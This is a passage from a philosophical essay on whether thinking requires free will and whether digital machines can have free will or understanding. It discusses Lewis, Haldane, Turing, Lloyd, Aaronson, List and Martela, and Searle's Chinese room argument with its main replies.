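C. S. Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. He replaced "irrational" with "non-rational", adopted the two senses of "because" and concentrated on this connection. Smilde reports that Anscombe thought the new version was a real improvement. In 1981 she wrote that his question was still unanswered: "What is the connection between grounds and the actual occurrence of the belief?"

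The new version also counts against the demand for free will, because C. S. Lewis now held that the truth a person knows must determine the act of knowing it. Haldane had made a similar point about belief in 1932, when he complained that chemistry would determine his opinions instead of logic. Both men wanted the right things to determine beliefs, rather than leave them undetermined, and a reasoner who meets that standard may have no power to conclude anything else.

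Anscombe's views show that one can separate the question of free will from the question of valid thought. She had rejected C. S. Lewis's argument that natural causes are incompatible with valid thought. But Kenny reports that later, in her inaugural lecture at Cambridge, she agreed with Lucas that if physical processes beyond my control determine my movements, my freedom is an illusion.

### The calculator and its designer

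A pocket calculator shows how a physical cause can lead to a correct answer without luck. If you type 12 × 12, the keys you press and the state of the circuits fix the display at 144. The answer is right because the maker arranged the circuits so that electrical changes in them correspond to steps in arithmetic. A simpler example is a lamp on a wire with two switches, one after the other. Current reaches the lamp only when both switches are closed, so if a closed switch stands for a true statement, the lamp lights exactly when both statements are true.

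Now suppose a second calculator is broken and always displays 144. It is also right about 12 × 12, and physical causes fix its display just as firmly. But if you type 12 × 13, only the working calculator changes its answer to 156. The important difference is that the working calculator's answer depends on the question. A person's belief can similarly depend on evidence. If noticing a wet road leads you to conclude that it rained, and noticing a burst pipe would have led you to a different conclusion, the evidence is among the causes of your belief. This is at least part of the connection that C. S. Lewis asked for.

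Haldane withdrew his argument in "I Repent an Error" (1954). In *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023), the philosopher Victor Reppert quotes Benjamin Fain's summary of Haldane's answer, which was that computers obey the laws of physics and still act in full accordance with the laws of logic. This second-hand evidence suggests that computers prompted the retraction. Haldane was already a materialist by then. He had explained his change of view in "Why I Am a Materialist" (1940), adding that he did not mean that he was a machine. Reppert notes that the 1940 essay did not answer the argument of 1927.

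A defender of the argument can reply, as one speaker does in a dialogue by Popper, that the calculator gets its logic from its designer, who reasoned freely. The other speaker, a physicalist, answers that natural selection, learning and schooling do for brains what a designer does for a computer, although selection is not a designer. When a child works out 12 × 13, we don't say that the teacher who taught the child to multiply is doing the calculation.

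Natural selection does not reward truth as such, and according to Internet Infidels, C. S. Lewis concluded from this that the neurological processes it favours cannot be rational. But survival can favour accurate beliefs, since an animal that often misjudges which branches will hold its weight is unlikely to live long. Selection gives us less reason to trust our beliefs about subjects remote from survival, such as metaphysics, where we may well be less reliable.

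Popper accepts that a computer is a counterexample to Haldane's argument as worded, but he thinks a revised version succeeds. Computers and brains make mistakes, so there must be a standard they fall short of. The standard can't be a particular machine or textbook, because those may contain mistakes too. It isn't a physical property either, since two computers made of very different parts can both follow logic, while a tiny physical difference may make one of two similar computers go wrong. Popper concludes that materialism may be true, but that a materialist has no right to claim that rational argument supports it.

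The argument gives materialists something to explain, but it doesn't support the premise about free will. Someone can believe both that the laws of logic are abstract and that determinism is true. On that view, a valid argument is valid whether or not anyone could help accepting it. The designer reply is stronger as a point about meaning, if the calculator's display is about numbers only because people built it and use it that way. That would be a reason to deny that the calculator understands arithmetic, whether or not it could have displayed something else.

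### Thoughts that nobody chose

Many thoughts are involuntary. You may be reading when it occurs to you that you left the oven on. You didn't decide to think this, and you couldn't have decided to without already having the thought in mind. The thought may still be a sensible conclusion from what you remember about leaving the house.

Reasoning can also be compulsive. A man might factorise the number on every car he passes and be unable to stop, even though he wants to. When he sees 91, he works out that it is 7 × 13. In Kenny's terms, he lacks even liberty of spontaneity, because he is doing something he doesn't want to do. He needs help because he can't stop thinking, so it would be strange to say that he isn't thinking.

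A proof can leave a thinker with no choice about what to believe. One example is Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors are not on the list. For example, 2, 3 and 5 give 31, a new prime. Once you have followed the proof, you can't decide to believe that the primes run out, even for a thousand pounds, though you could pretend to. If thinking required the power to reach a different conclusion, following this proof would be a poorer example of thinking than guessing.

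A defender could answer that you were free to stop reading or to check each step. Often you are, but that is freedom to choose whether to think, and the man who can't stop factorising lacks it. Descartes argued differently in his *Meditations* that we are most free when we see the truth so clearly that we don't hesitate. That kind of freedom doesn't include being able to judge otherwise, so determinism wouldn't take it away.

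These cases involve three abilities that "free will" can run together:

- **Freedom to act** is control over what you do, including whether you continue to think about something.
- **Freedom to judge** is the power to accept or reject a conclusion when the evidence is the same.
- **Responsiveness to reasons** is the ability to reach a different conclusion when the evidence is different, because you recognise that it matters.

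Thinking doesn't always require freedom to act, since a completely paralysed person can think, and so can the compulsive factoriser, who cannot stop. It doesn't always require freedom to judge either, because someone who understands Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes isn't free to judge otherwise. Responsiveness to reasons is a much more plausible requirement, at least for reasoning. Someone who followed every step of the proof and remained certain that the primes run out would seem to have stopped reasoning about the question. This requirement doesn't apply to every thought, since a daydream isn't a response to evidence, and the responsiveness can't have to be perfect, since nobody responds perfectly to reasons.

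Determinism is compatible with this ability. A deterministic process can reach different conclusions from different evidence, as the calculator gives different answers to different questions. But such dependence may not be enough. A thermostat's behaviour depends on the temperature, yet few people would say that it recognises the temperature as a reason to turn on the heating. Whether a machine can recognise something as a reason is a question about understanding.

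We deliberate as if several options were open, so deciding what to do may seem to need more freedom than deciding what to believe. *Determinism and Luck* reports an answer by the American philosopher Hilary Bok. Even if determinism is true, we still have to weigh our options because we can't predict our own future actions, and our weighing them can be one of the causes of what we do. This may not satisfy someone who thinks that moral responsibility requires more, but a person who isn't responsible for her decision has still thought about it.

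### Freedom as a test

Freedom is also hard to use as a test of whether something thinks. Hauser, defending his pocket calculator, argues that we can't check whether other people have an inner feeling of freedom, and that without appealing to this feeling we can't establish freedom even in ourselves. He adds that a critic of thinking machines would have to show that some human acts are free in the libertarian sense and that no computer's acts are or ever could be. He doesn't see how anyone could show this without appealing to the feeling of freedom.

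The half of the argument about other people is less convincing because we can know about their mental states indirectly, as Mays said of consciousness. The feeling itself is the weaker part of the argument, for the reason Kenny gave against Johnson.

The other half is stronger. Hauser is much more certain that he and other people have beliefs and desires than that libertarianism is true, and so are most of us. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that the brain is deterministic. If thinking required libertarian freedom, they would also have discovered that nobody had ever thought. It would be more reasonable to conclude that thinking doesn't require that kind of freedom.

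A libertarian can reply that, since we obviously think, the neuroscientists could never make such a discovery. This reply draws a conclusion about the brain without examining any brains, so it is acceptable only if we have a strong independent reason to believe that thinking needs libertarian freedom. The argument from reasoning does not provide one.

Kenny applied the same standard to language. Nobody has established that human speakers are exempt from determinism, so he saw no reason to require a computer to be exempt before accepting that it could use language. He left open whether using language requires some power to do otherwise, but he thought people could have such a power even if determinism were true.

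## Can a digital machine have free will?

Even if thinking requires free will, that rules out thinking computers only if computers can't have free will. The usual argument that they can't is that a computer's program and input determine everything it does. If that argument is good, it applies to every digital computer, however advanced.

### Turing's roulette wheel

In his 1951 radio talk, Turing said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but the behaviour of a programmed digital computer is completely determined. He saw two ways to reconcile these. Our feeling of free will may be an illusion, in which case the computer lacks nothing that we have. Or we may really have free will but nobody can tell from our behaviour, in which case a machine that imitates a man perfectly is still "a mere sham". Turing did not know how to decide between the two, but he said that either way,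 a machine that imitates a brain has to *appear* to have free will. He suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, whose atoms decay at unpredictable times.

He then added that even this isn't necessary, because it is easy to design a machine that looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. In 1948 he had proposed using the digits of π. For example, a robot could turn left for an odd digit and right for an even one. Since π begins 3.14159, the robot would go left, left, right, left, left, left. An observer who doesn't know the rule will see no pattern, even though someone who knows it can work out every turn in advance.

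Present-day language models usually have an element like this. The program calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one using pseudorandom numbers, which a fixed rule generates from a starting number called the seed. In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a watermark he devised while working at OpenAI. The watermark makes the picks follow a secret pseudorandom pattern, so anyone with the key can recognise the text as machine-made. Ordinary users would notice no difference, and it would be odd to say the watermark had made the model more or less free.

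### Chance and control

Some readers think Turing believed that free will depends on determinism being false. In "Nature of Spirit", a short essay he never published, he wrote that we have a will that can determine what the atoms do in some part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had defended a similar view in a popular 1928 book, which Turing borrowed from his school library. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, credits Turing with the view that there is room for freedom in the universe's boundary conditions, such as its starting state, rather than in its laws.

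The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that Turing's later papers don't support the indeterminist reading. In 1950 he mentioned that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". He also accepted the digits of π as a substitute for a random element, which they couldn't be if real randomness were what mattered.

Chance alone doesn't give anyone control. A delivery robot that spins a roulette wheel at a fork in the road could have taken the other road, but only in the sense that the ball could have landed elsewhere. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, points out that people toss a coin when they can't decide, and the coin then determines what they do. Even Eddington thought it beneath the mind's dignity to put it at the mercy of uncaused impulses. He wanted decisions to belong to the mind without being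 physically determined, and he admitted that this involved "some degree of supernaturalism".

A random element can still be useful if something else makes the choice. Turing's program for finding a number equal to the square of the sum of its digits could try numbers at random and accept one only if it passed the program's own check. Any control the program has over the result comes from this check, which can be completely deterministic.

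### Does free will depend on the observer?

Proudfoot's own reading starts from Turing's 1948 remark that the idea of intelligence is "emotional rather than mathematical". Turing meant that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person may see intelligence in a machine, while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, and colour is a common example. On this view, a tomato is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light, even though its particles have no colour.

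Proudfoot thinks Turing's remarks suggest the same account of free will, on which something has free will if and only if it appears to have it to normal observers in normal conditions. For a learning machine, the observer is a teacher who doesn't know what goes on inside it. Turing said we should be pleased when a machine surprises us, as we are when a pupil does something that nobody explicitly taught him. On Proudfoot's account, such a machine can be the source of its own behaviour even if it is deterministic, just as a tomato can be red although its particles are not.

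This reading is hard to reconcile with the two ways out that Turing offered in the broadcast. It implies that people who normally appear free to one another are free, so their freedom can't be an illusion. It also rules out a free will that never shows in behaviour. Yet Turing treated both as possibilities and said he couldn't decide between them. Proudfoot has better evidence later in the broadcast, where Turing says that if a program did something interesting that we hadn't anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something. Copeland takes Turing to have called the machine's apparent freedom a sham, but Turing said this only about the second way out.

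The account also has a problem, whether or not Turing held it. A physicist who knows all about light still sees a tomato as red, but people tend to stop regarding a machine as free once they know how it works. Turing made much the same point about brains in 1952, when he said that as soon as we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we regard what it does as "unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. The account therefore needs a reason to treat observers who don't know how a machine or brain works as the normal ones. Otherwise, it implies that humans could lose their free will if everybody learned how the brain works.

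### Why you can't always predict your own decisions

Lloyd tries to explain the feeling of freedom with a theorem. He argues that even a deterministic decision-maker has, in general, no faster way to find out what it will decide than to make the decision.

One version of the proof adapts Turing's result about halting. But a program that might run forever is a poor model of someone who has to decide by a deadline, so Lloyd adds a version with a time limit, using a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. In this version, every decision-maker answers yes or no to a question, and giving no answer within T steps counts as no. Suppose a predictor could correctly forecast, within T steps, any decision-maker's answer to any question. A decision-maker called Rebel defeats it in the same way that the program `contrary` defeats any judge of halting. Given its own text, Rebel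 runs the predictor to forecast its own answer and then gives the opposite one. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so Rebel also finishes within T steps, and the predictor's forecast is wrong.

A predictor that takes longer than T steps can succeed, because Rebel runs out of time while waiting for the forecast. Rebel's failure to answer counts as a no, which the predictor can correctly report. So any method that works for every decision-maker must sometimes take longer than the decision-maker does. Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

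The theorem is about methods that work in every case, so a particular decision can still be easy to predict. For years, Lloyd writes, he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would. The theorem is also about the number of steps, not the time they take, so a faster computer could in principle simulate your brain and announce your decision before you reached it.

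A system can be hard to predict without being in control of what it does. Turing's small number program at Manchester was very hard to predict, but it made no choices. Lloyd doesn't claim that unpredictability amounts to control. He says compatibilists can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while people who think determinism rules out free will can take them to explain an illusion.

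Lloyd's "Turing test for free will" tests whether something is likely to *believe* that it has free will. The subject asks itself whether it makes decisions, whether it does so by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate, whether it can at least partly model its own behaviour and that of others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. It passes if it answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself, but Lloyd thinks that a phone's operating system meets the criteria and need not be conscious to do so. He warns that someone could build a trivial device that answers "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions. A chatbot's answers would call for similar caution, since it could have learned from its training text what people say about their own freedom.

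### Copies and reruns

Lloyd's theorems apply equally to brains and computers, provided a computer can simulate both. Aaronson proposes a physical difference between them. In his 2024 talk, he calls AI as we now use it "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible". You can save the complete state of a digital program and run a copy to find out what the original will do, but this may be impossible with a person.

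Aaronson bases this suggestion on the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, by which no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Measuring such a state generally destroys it without revealing everything about it. Whether this limits the copying of people depends on how the brain works. If the firing of neurons and the connections between them contain everything relevant to a person's decisions, someone could in principle copy a brain as we copy a file. But if molecular details also affect what she decides, nobody could copy those details well enough to give reliable odds on her choices far in the future without changing who she is. Aaronson doesn't claim to know which is true, but says that experiments could in principle answer the question.

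Aaronson also rejects the common argument that whatever isn't determined must be random. In a lecture, *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, he explains that a process is random if its possible outcomes have definite probabilities, as with the decay of a radium atom. But a particle that has been travelling in an unknown quantum state since soon after the Big Bang might enter someone's skull and influence a decision, and nobody could have calculated the odds. He calls this Knightian uncertainty, a term from economics for uncertainty that we can't express as a probability.

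If free will requires being able to do something else when the whole past is the same, computers don't have it. Suppose we give a digital assistant the request "Book a table for two" and the random seed 7, and it chooses the Italian restaurant over another one. If we restore the program to exactly its earlier state and run it again with the same request and seed, it will book the Italian restaurant for the same stated reasons, however many times we repeat this. Large models on shared hardware don't always repeat themselves exactly, because the order in which processors add up numbers can affect the rounding. But engineers can remove this variation, and doing so would hardly take away the assistant's freedom.

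But like the working calculator, the assistant can give a different answer to a different question. If the request adds that one diner can't eat wheat, it chooses the other restaurant, which has more wheat-free food. So the reruns don't show that it ignores relevant considerations.

We can apply the same test to a person. If an honest official refuses a bribe, and we rewind the world to the moment before a thousand times, she might refuse every time. This doesn't make her seem less free, since she has the same good reasons each time. If she took the bribe in half of the reruns, with exactly the same character and thoughts beforehand, her refusal would begin to look like luck. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen used a series of imagined replays like this in 2000 to show how hard it is to explain free will even if determinism is false.

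Aaronson's unknown particles don't avoid this problem. If one of them determines my decision, I have no more control over that decision than over a roulette wheel, even if nobody knows the odds. Vanessa Kosoy makes a related objection in a comment on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*. She decides what to do by working out which plan best serves her goals, so she has reasons for what she does, which makes her largely predictable.

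Aaronson says only that unpredictability seems *necessary* for free will, not that it is enough. He says he would be convinced that he had no free will if, after making a choice, he were shown a correct prediction of it written on a card beforehand. This standard seems too demanding if it applies to single choices, because Lloyd's wife could have written such a card before every lunch and he would still have ordered what he wanted.

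The standard also might not exclude all digital machines. We could connect the assistant to a lava lamp and let tiny changes in the lamp influence its choices, so that nobody could predict them exactly. Aaronson replies, in a discussion below the talk, that the assistant would behave just as intelligently with the lamp unplugged. He suspects that intelligence and unpredictability are much harder to separate in a brain. If so, the difference might matter to whether an exact copy of you would *be* you, or to what it means to kill something that has backups. But we would still need to explain why inseparable noise makes a choice more one's own.

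### Choice as part of the best explanation

Other accounts start with what free will does. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, took this approach in "Free Will – Even for Robots" (2000). He was a compatibilist and wanted to know which aspects of free will would make robots more useful. He distinguished having choices from being aware of them. A simple chess program has choices in his sense, because it considers several legal moves and plays the one it rates highest. To be aware of its choices, a machine must also represent that it has them. McCarthy thought that young children and fairly simple computer systems can represent "I can, but I won't" and act accordingly. This awareness is useful because a robot that keeps track of what it could have done can learn from a bad choice.

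McCarthy thinks free will comes in degrees and kinds. Reducing Suffering's *why free will is not an illusion* also holds that animals and robots have it to varying degrees, even though they work mechanically. This makes it easier to say that a chess program has a little free will, though its freedom is so narrow that many people would not call it free will.

The philosopher Christian List sets a higher standard in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019). He requires three things:

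- **Intentional agency:** the system acts on goals and beliefs.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Control:** its intentions bring about what it does.

A deterministic program seems unable to meet the requirement of alternative possibilities. List answers that physics and psychology describe the world at different levels, and that a process can be deterministic at one level and not at another. Take a robot that has to deliver a parcel by noon, believes that two bridges are open, and has no preference between them. Millions of patterns of bits in its memory fit this description. From some, it will take the north bridge, and from others the south. So at the level of goals and beliefs, both routes are possible, although each exact pattern of bits leads to only one. Rerunning the program with the same seed fixes every bit, so by List's account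 it tests for alternatives at the wrong level.

A critic can reply that this makes alternatives too easy to find. If we describe a coin toss roughly enough, both heads and tails are possible, but only because we have left out how hard someone flicked the coin. List's defence is that we need goals and beliefs to explain what people do, so they are more than a rough way to talk about atoms. We couldn't explain why someone went to the dentist from the positions of her atoms. A coin also fails his other two requirements, because it has no goals or beliefs. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a real alternative has to be open given *all* the facts. But, as Kenny argued about language, we shouldn't demand more of computers than of people. If List's answer works for people, determinism is no reason to deny alternatives to computers.

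In "Can AI Systems Have Free Will?" (2025), List applies the account to machines. He argues that a system has free will, in the sense he thinks useful, if we have good explanatory reasons to regard it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls the resulting actions. He thinks we should look for these reasons rather than for indeterministic algorithms or unpredictability.

The Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some systems built on language models already meet these conditions. One of his two main examples is Voyager, a program from 2023 that plays the computer game *Minecraft* using the language model GPT-4. Voyager proposes tasks for itself, writes code to carry them out, checks whether they have succeeded, and stores the code that works for later use. It chooses tasks to suit its situation, so in a desert it may learn to collect sand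 and cactus before it looks for iron. Martela's other example is an imaginary assassin drone. He argues that we can't make sense of what either does without saying that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this *functional* free will and doesn't claim that either system is conscious.

Voyager responds to its circumstances in ways that matter to its tasks, but it is less clear that this can be explained *only* by giving it goals. A programmer might explain an odd choice better by pointing to a sentence in the instructions that Voyager sends to GPT-4. Those instructions also contain its overall aim, which is to discover as many different things as possible. Voyager's designers chose that aim, and Voyager picks only the steps towards it. This doesn't refute Martela, since people didn't choose to have hunger or curiosity either, but it raises the question of what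 makes a goal a system's own.

### Whose goals are they?

Johannes Jaeger and colleagues give a biological answer in "Naturalizing Relevance Realization" (2024). Before anyone can solve a problem by following rules, they argue, something has to determine what matters and turn a vague situation into a definite problem. All organisms, even bacteria, can do this because they have to keep themselves alive. A cell makes the membrane and enzymes it needs to keep making them. Sugar matters to a bacterium because this process stops without food. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can fully capture the ability to pick out what is relevant, and that agency is therefore not computational.

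The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell also connects agency with life in *Free Agents* (2023). He traces it from the first cells, which had to work to stay alive, to animals that can weigh options and plan. Unlike List, he thinks it matters that physics is not deterministic. In his view, the lowest-level physical details don't completely fix what happens next, so the organism as a whole can settle it for its own reasons.

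The argument against computers that these views suggest is:

1. To have free will, a system must act for goals of its own.
2. Only a system that has to maintain itself has goals of its own.
3. A digital computer doesn't have to maintain itself.
4. So no digital computer has free will.

List and Martela can accept the opening premise, because they also require intentional agency, but they disagree with Jaeger and Mitchell over the claim about self-maintenance. List and Martela hold that a system has goals if we need to mention them to explain what it does, while Jaeger and Mitchell hold that something must also be at stake for the system.

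A chess program usually gives each position a score and chooses moves that lead to the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same program will play just as hard to lose. We would explain its moves by different goals before and after the change, but neither version is better or worse off when it gets what it is "trying" to get. A bacterium, by contrast, would die if it swam away from its food. This difference seems real, and an explanation that mentions only behaviour can miss it.

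But the difference doesn't show that goals must come from self-maintenance. People on hunger strike pursue a goal that threatens their survival, and it is as much their own as any goal. Jaeger or Mitchell could answer that only a creature that already has something at stake can come to care about justice. That may be how such goals arose in us, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could produce them. A system's goals might also become its own because it can examine them, notice conflicts between them and revise them in light of what it learns. Voyager doesn't do this with the aim its designers gave it, but nothing in the idea of a digital computer rules it out.

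The claim that computers don't have to maintain themselves is true of a laptop, which needs electricity but does nothing to get it and didn't produce its own parts. It might not be true of a robot that was directed by a digital computer and had to find its own energy and repair or replace its own parts. Mitchell discusses artificial agents in the epilogue to his book and doesn't rule them out. Jaeger and colleagues would object that no algorithm could determine what was relevant to the robot. The robot's program could still be as deterministic as any other, so their objection would have to rest on the nature of relevance rather than on the program's inability to do otherwise.

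## Can symbol processing amount to understanding?

In John Searle's view, a robot that found its own energy and repaired its own parts could still understand nothing. If it did this by running a program, it would only be handling symbols, and one can handle symbols without knowing what they mean. Searle allows that the program might answer every question as well as a person would, so improving its performance would not refute his argument.

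### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story doesn't say so. The program could answer such questions too, because it contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. The program's supporters said it literally understood the stories.

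Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes, and specify which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. He doesn't know that the people outside are sending in stories and questions, or that they read what he hands back as answers. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions in English equally well, and he understands those, but he still doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. Since a computer running the program would have nothing that he lacks, he concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

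The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes precursors of the idea. In 1948 Turing wrote about a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions and need not know that the result is a game of chess. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

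Searle rejects what he calls strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough by itself for having a mind. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He even accepts that a digital computer can think, in the sense that we could describe a brain as running some program.

### What the room adds to the argument

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated the argument as premises, which in slightly simplified form are:

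1. Computer programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not enough by itself for semantics.
4. So no program is enough by itself for a mind.

The opening premise is true in the sense that programs are formal, because we define them by what happens to the symbols, whatever the symbols stand for. The three-line table for adding strokes, for example, doesn't mention numbers. But a program in this sense is an abstract object that does nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. Only a running computer can, and that is a physical system with causes and effects. David Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

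Searle has a good answer to the parody. A recipe makes a crumbly cake only if the cook uses flour and butter, but strong AI implies that the ingredients of a mind don't matter. The same program could run on silicon chips, water pipes or a person with a rule book. If running it is enough for understanding, it must be enough in all of these cases. A supporter of strong AI therefore can't appeal to a physical property that only some of them have, but can appeal to the pattern they share, in which states cause other states. The definition of "program" doesn't settle whether such a pattern is enough for meaning, so Searle's argument still depends on the third premise.

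Searle says the third premise is "At one level [...] true by definition." That is right if it means only that the shape of a symbol doesn't fix what it stands for. Nothing about the strokes in `1 1 + 1` makes them stand for apples or days. But supporters of strong AI can accept this and still believe that a system running a rich enough program would have states that mean something. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, therefore object that the premise begs the question, because it already carries 90 per cent of the weight of the conclusion. Classical AI research was a bet that the right manipulation of symbols, with the right connections to inputs and outputs, would produce the same mental states that people have.

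The room is supposed to provide the missing support for the third premise by describing a case in which all the symbol handling takes place without any understanding. If the case is what it seems to be, the premise is more than a definition. We therefore need to know whether anything in the room understands Chinese.

### Is Searle the right one to ask?

The systems reply, as Searle calls it, is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of that system, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Similarly, you understand English even though no single neuron in your brain does.

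Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Everything in the system would then be in him, so Searle argues that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because part of a person can do something that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jack Copeland's suggestion that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch one don't know how to solve a tensor equation. Similarly, something in Searle's head might understand Chinese although he does not.

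The philosopher David Cole developed this into what is now called the virtual mind reply. He points out that a program as good as a native speaker would have to answer questions about much more than restaurants. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be about Searle's height or breakfast, as his own answers in English would be. So if running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, that mind has its own beliefs and memories and is not Searle's. It could then understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't.

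Searle objects that the two supposed understanders are nothing like each other. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what Searle himself knows while he follows the rules, and Cole argues that a second mind might know something else. Searle's better objection is that good answers are the only reason to believe in the second mind, and whether good answers are enough is the question in dispute. He is right that the systems and virtual mind replies provide no positive evidence of understanding. However, he claims to have shown that a program can *never* be enough, and his own ignorance of Chinese doesn't show this if another mind might understand it.

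Searle also objects that the systems reply would put minds everywhere, since even a stomach can be described as processing information. This isn't a serious difficulty for strong AI, which requires the *right* program, and no one claims that a stomach runs a program for conversing in Chinese. However, he later argued that what a thing computes depends on the observer.

### The dark room

It is hard to believe that a man and some pieces of paper together understand Chinese, and Searle thinks that only someone in the grip of an ideology would find it plausible. Churchland and Churchland reply with an analogy to James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 proposal that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In their example, a critic pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room. This produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that Maxwell is wrong. In fact the magnet moves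 too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to produce visible light.

The Chinese room is a slow version of a computer in much the same way. If a language model uses each of its 100 billion weights once for every word fragment it produces, a clerk who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single fragment. Nobody has reliable intuitions about what such a process would amount to at full speed. Dennett thinks speed matters in itself, because a creature that can't respond to danger in time isn't intelligent. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems to be right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

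Searle could call the comparison unfair because electromagnetic radiation is a physical phenomenon that might turn out to have unexpected powers, while he holds that symbols, as such, have no physical powers. But a running program has physical effects, so this objection again depends on what "program" means. The more important difference is that Maxwell had a theory that accounted for the known behaviour of light, while nobody has an equally good theory of how computation could produce meaning. The dark room therefore shows that Searle's intuition is weak evidence, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe the opposite.

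Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. They think it has the wrong kind of organisation, because a brain processes signals in millions of pathways at once. Searle replies that a machine working one step at a time can compute any function that a parallel machine can. But the two machines would reach the same results by different steps, so this reply doesn't help against someone who thinks the steps matter. His better reply is to imagine a gymnasium full of English speakers, each doing the job of one unit in a neural network. He thinks it's obvious that neither the individuals nor the whole group would understand Chinese. This case has the right organisation, but it relies again on the intuition about what large groups can't do.

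### Connecting the symbols to the world

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen and eaten hamburgers. Supporters of the robot reply therefore want to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that they have conceded his main claim, because they now admit that handling symbols isn't enough without a connection to the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, and the symbols from the camera are as meaningless to him as the rest.

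The best rejoinder is Jerry Fodor's, from the comments that appeared with Searle's paper. He agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But Searle's example shows only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of connection between the symbols and the world, not that every connection is wrong. According to one family of theories, an internal state means *kiwi* if it has the right causal connection to kiwis. Nothing inside the system needs to know about that connection, just as the cells in your visual system don't need to know that they are connected to your eyes.

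These theories still have to explain which connection determines what a state means. If a hen in bad light also sets off the supposed kiwi state, we need some reason to say that the state means *kiwi* and misrepresented the hen, rather than that it means *kiwi or hen in bad light*. Philosophers have proposed several answers, but none is generally accepted.

The concession Searle extracts weakens the case for thinking computers less than he suggests. A robot with a camera can be controlled by an ordinary digital computer. If such a robot understood what it said, strong AI in Searle's strict sense might still be false, but the computer would be doing the work that a brain does in us.

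The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, restated the difficulty in "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each definition led only to more symbols they didn't understand. Harnad proposed that some words must get their meaning from an ability to recognise things by the senses. Other words can then be defined using these. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". A machine could meet this requirement, though Harnad suspects that even a robot whose symbols were grounded would lack the feeling of understanding.

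Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). They imagine two people who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts to answer in place of one of the islanders. The other islander doesn't notice during small talk. But when she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it knows nothing of bears or sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between form and something outside language.

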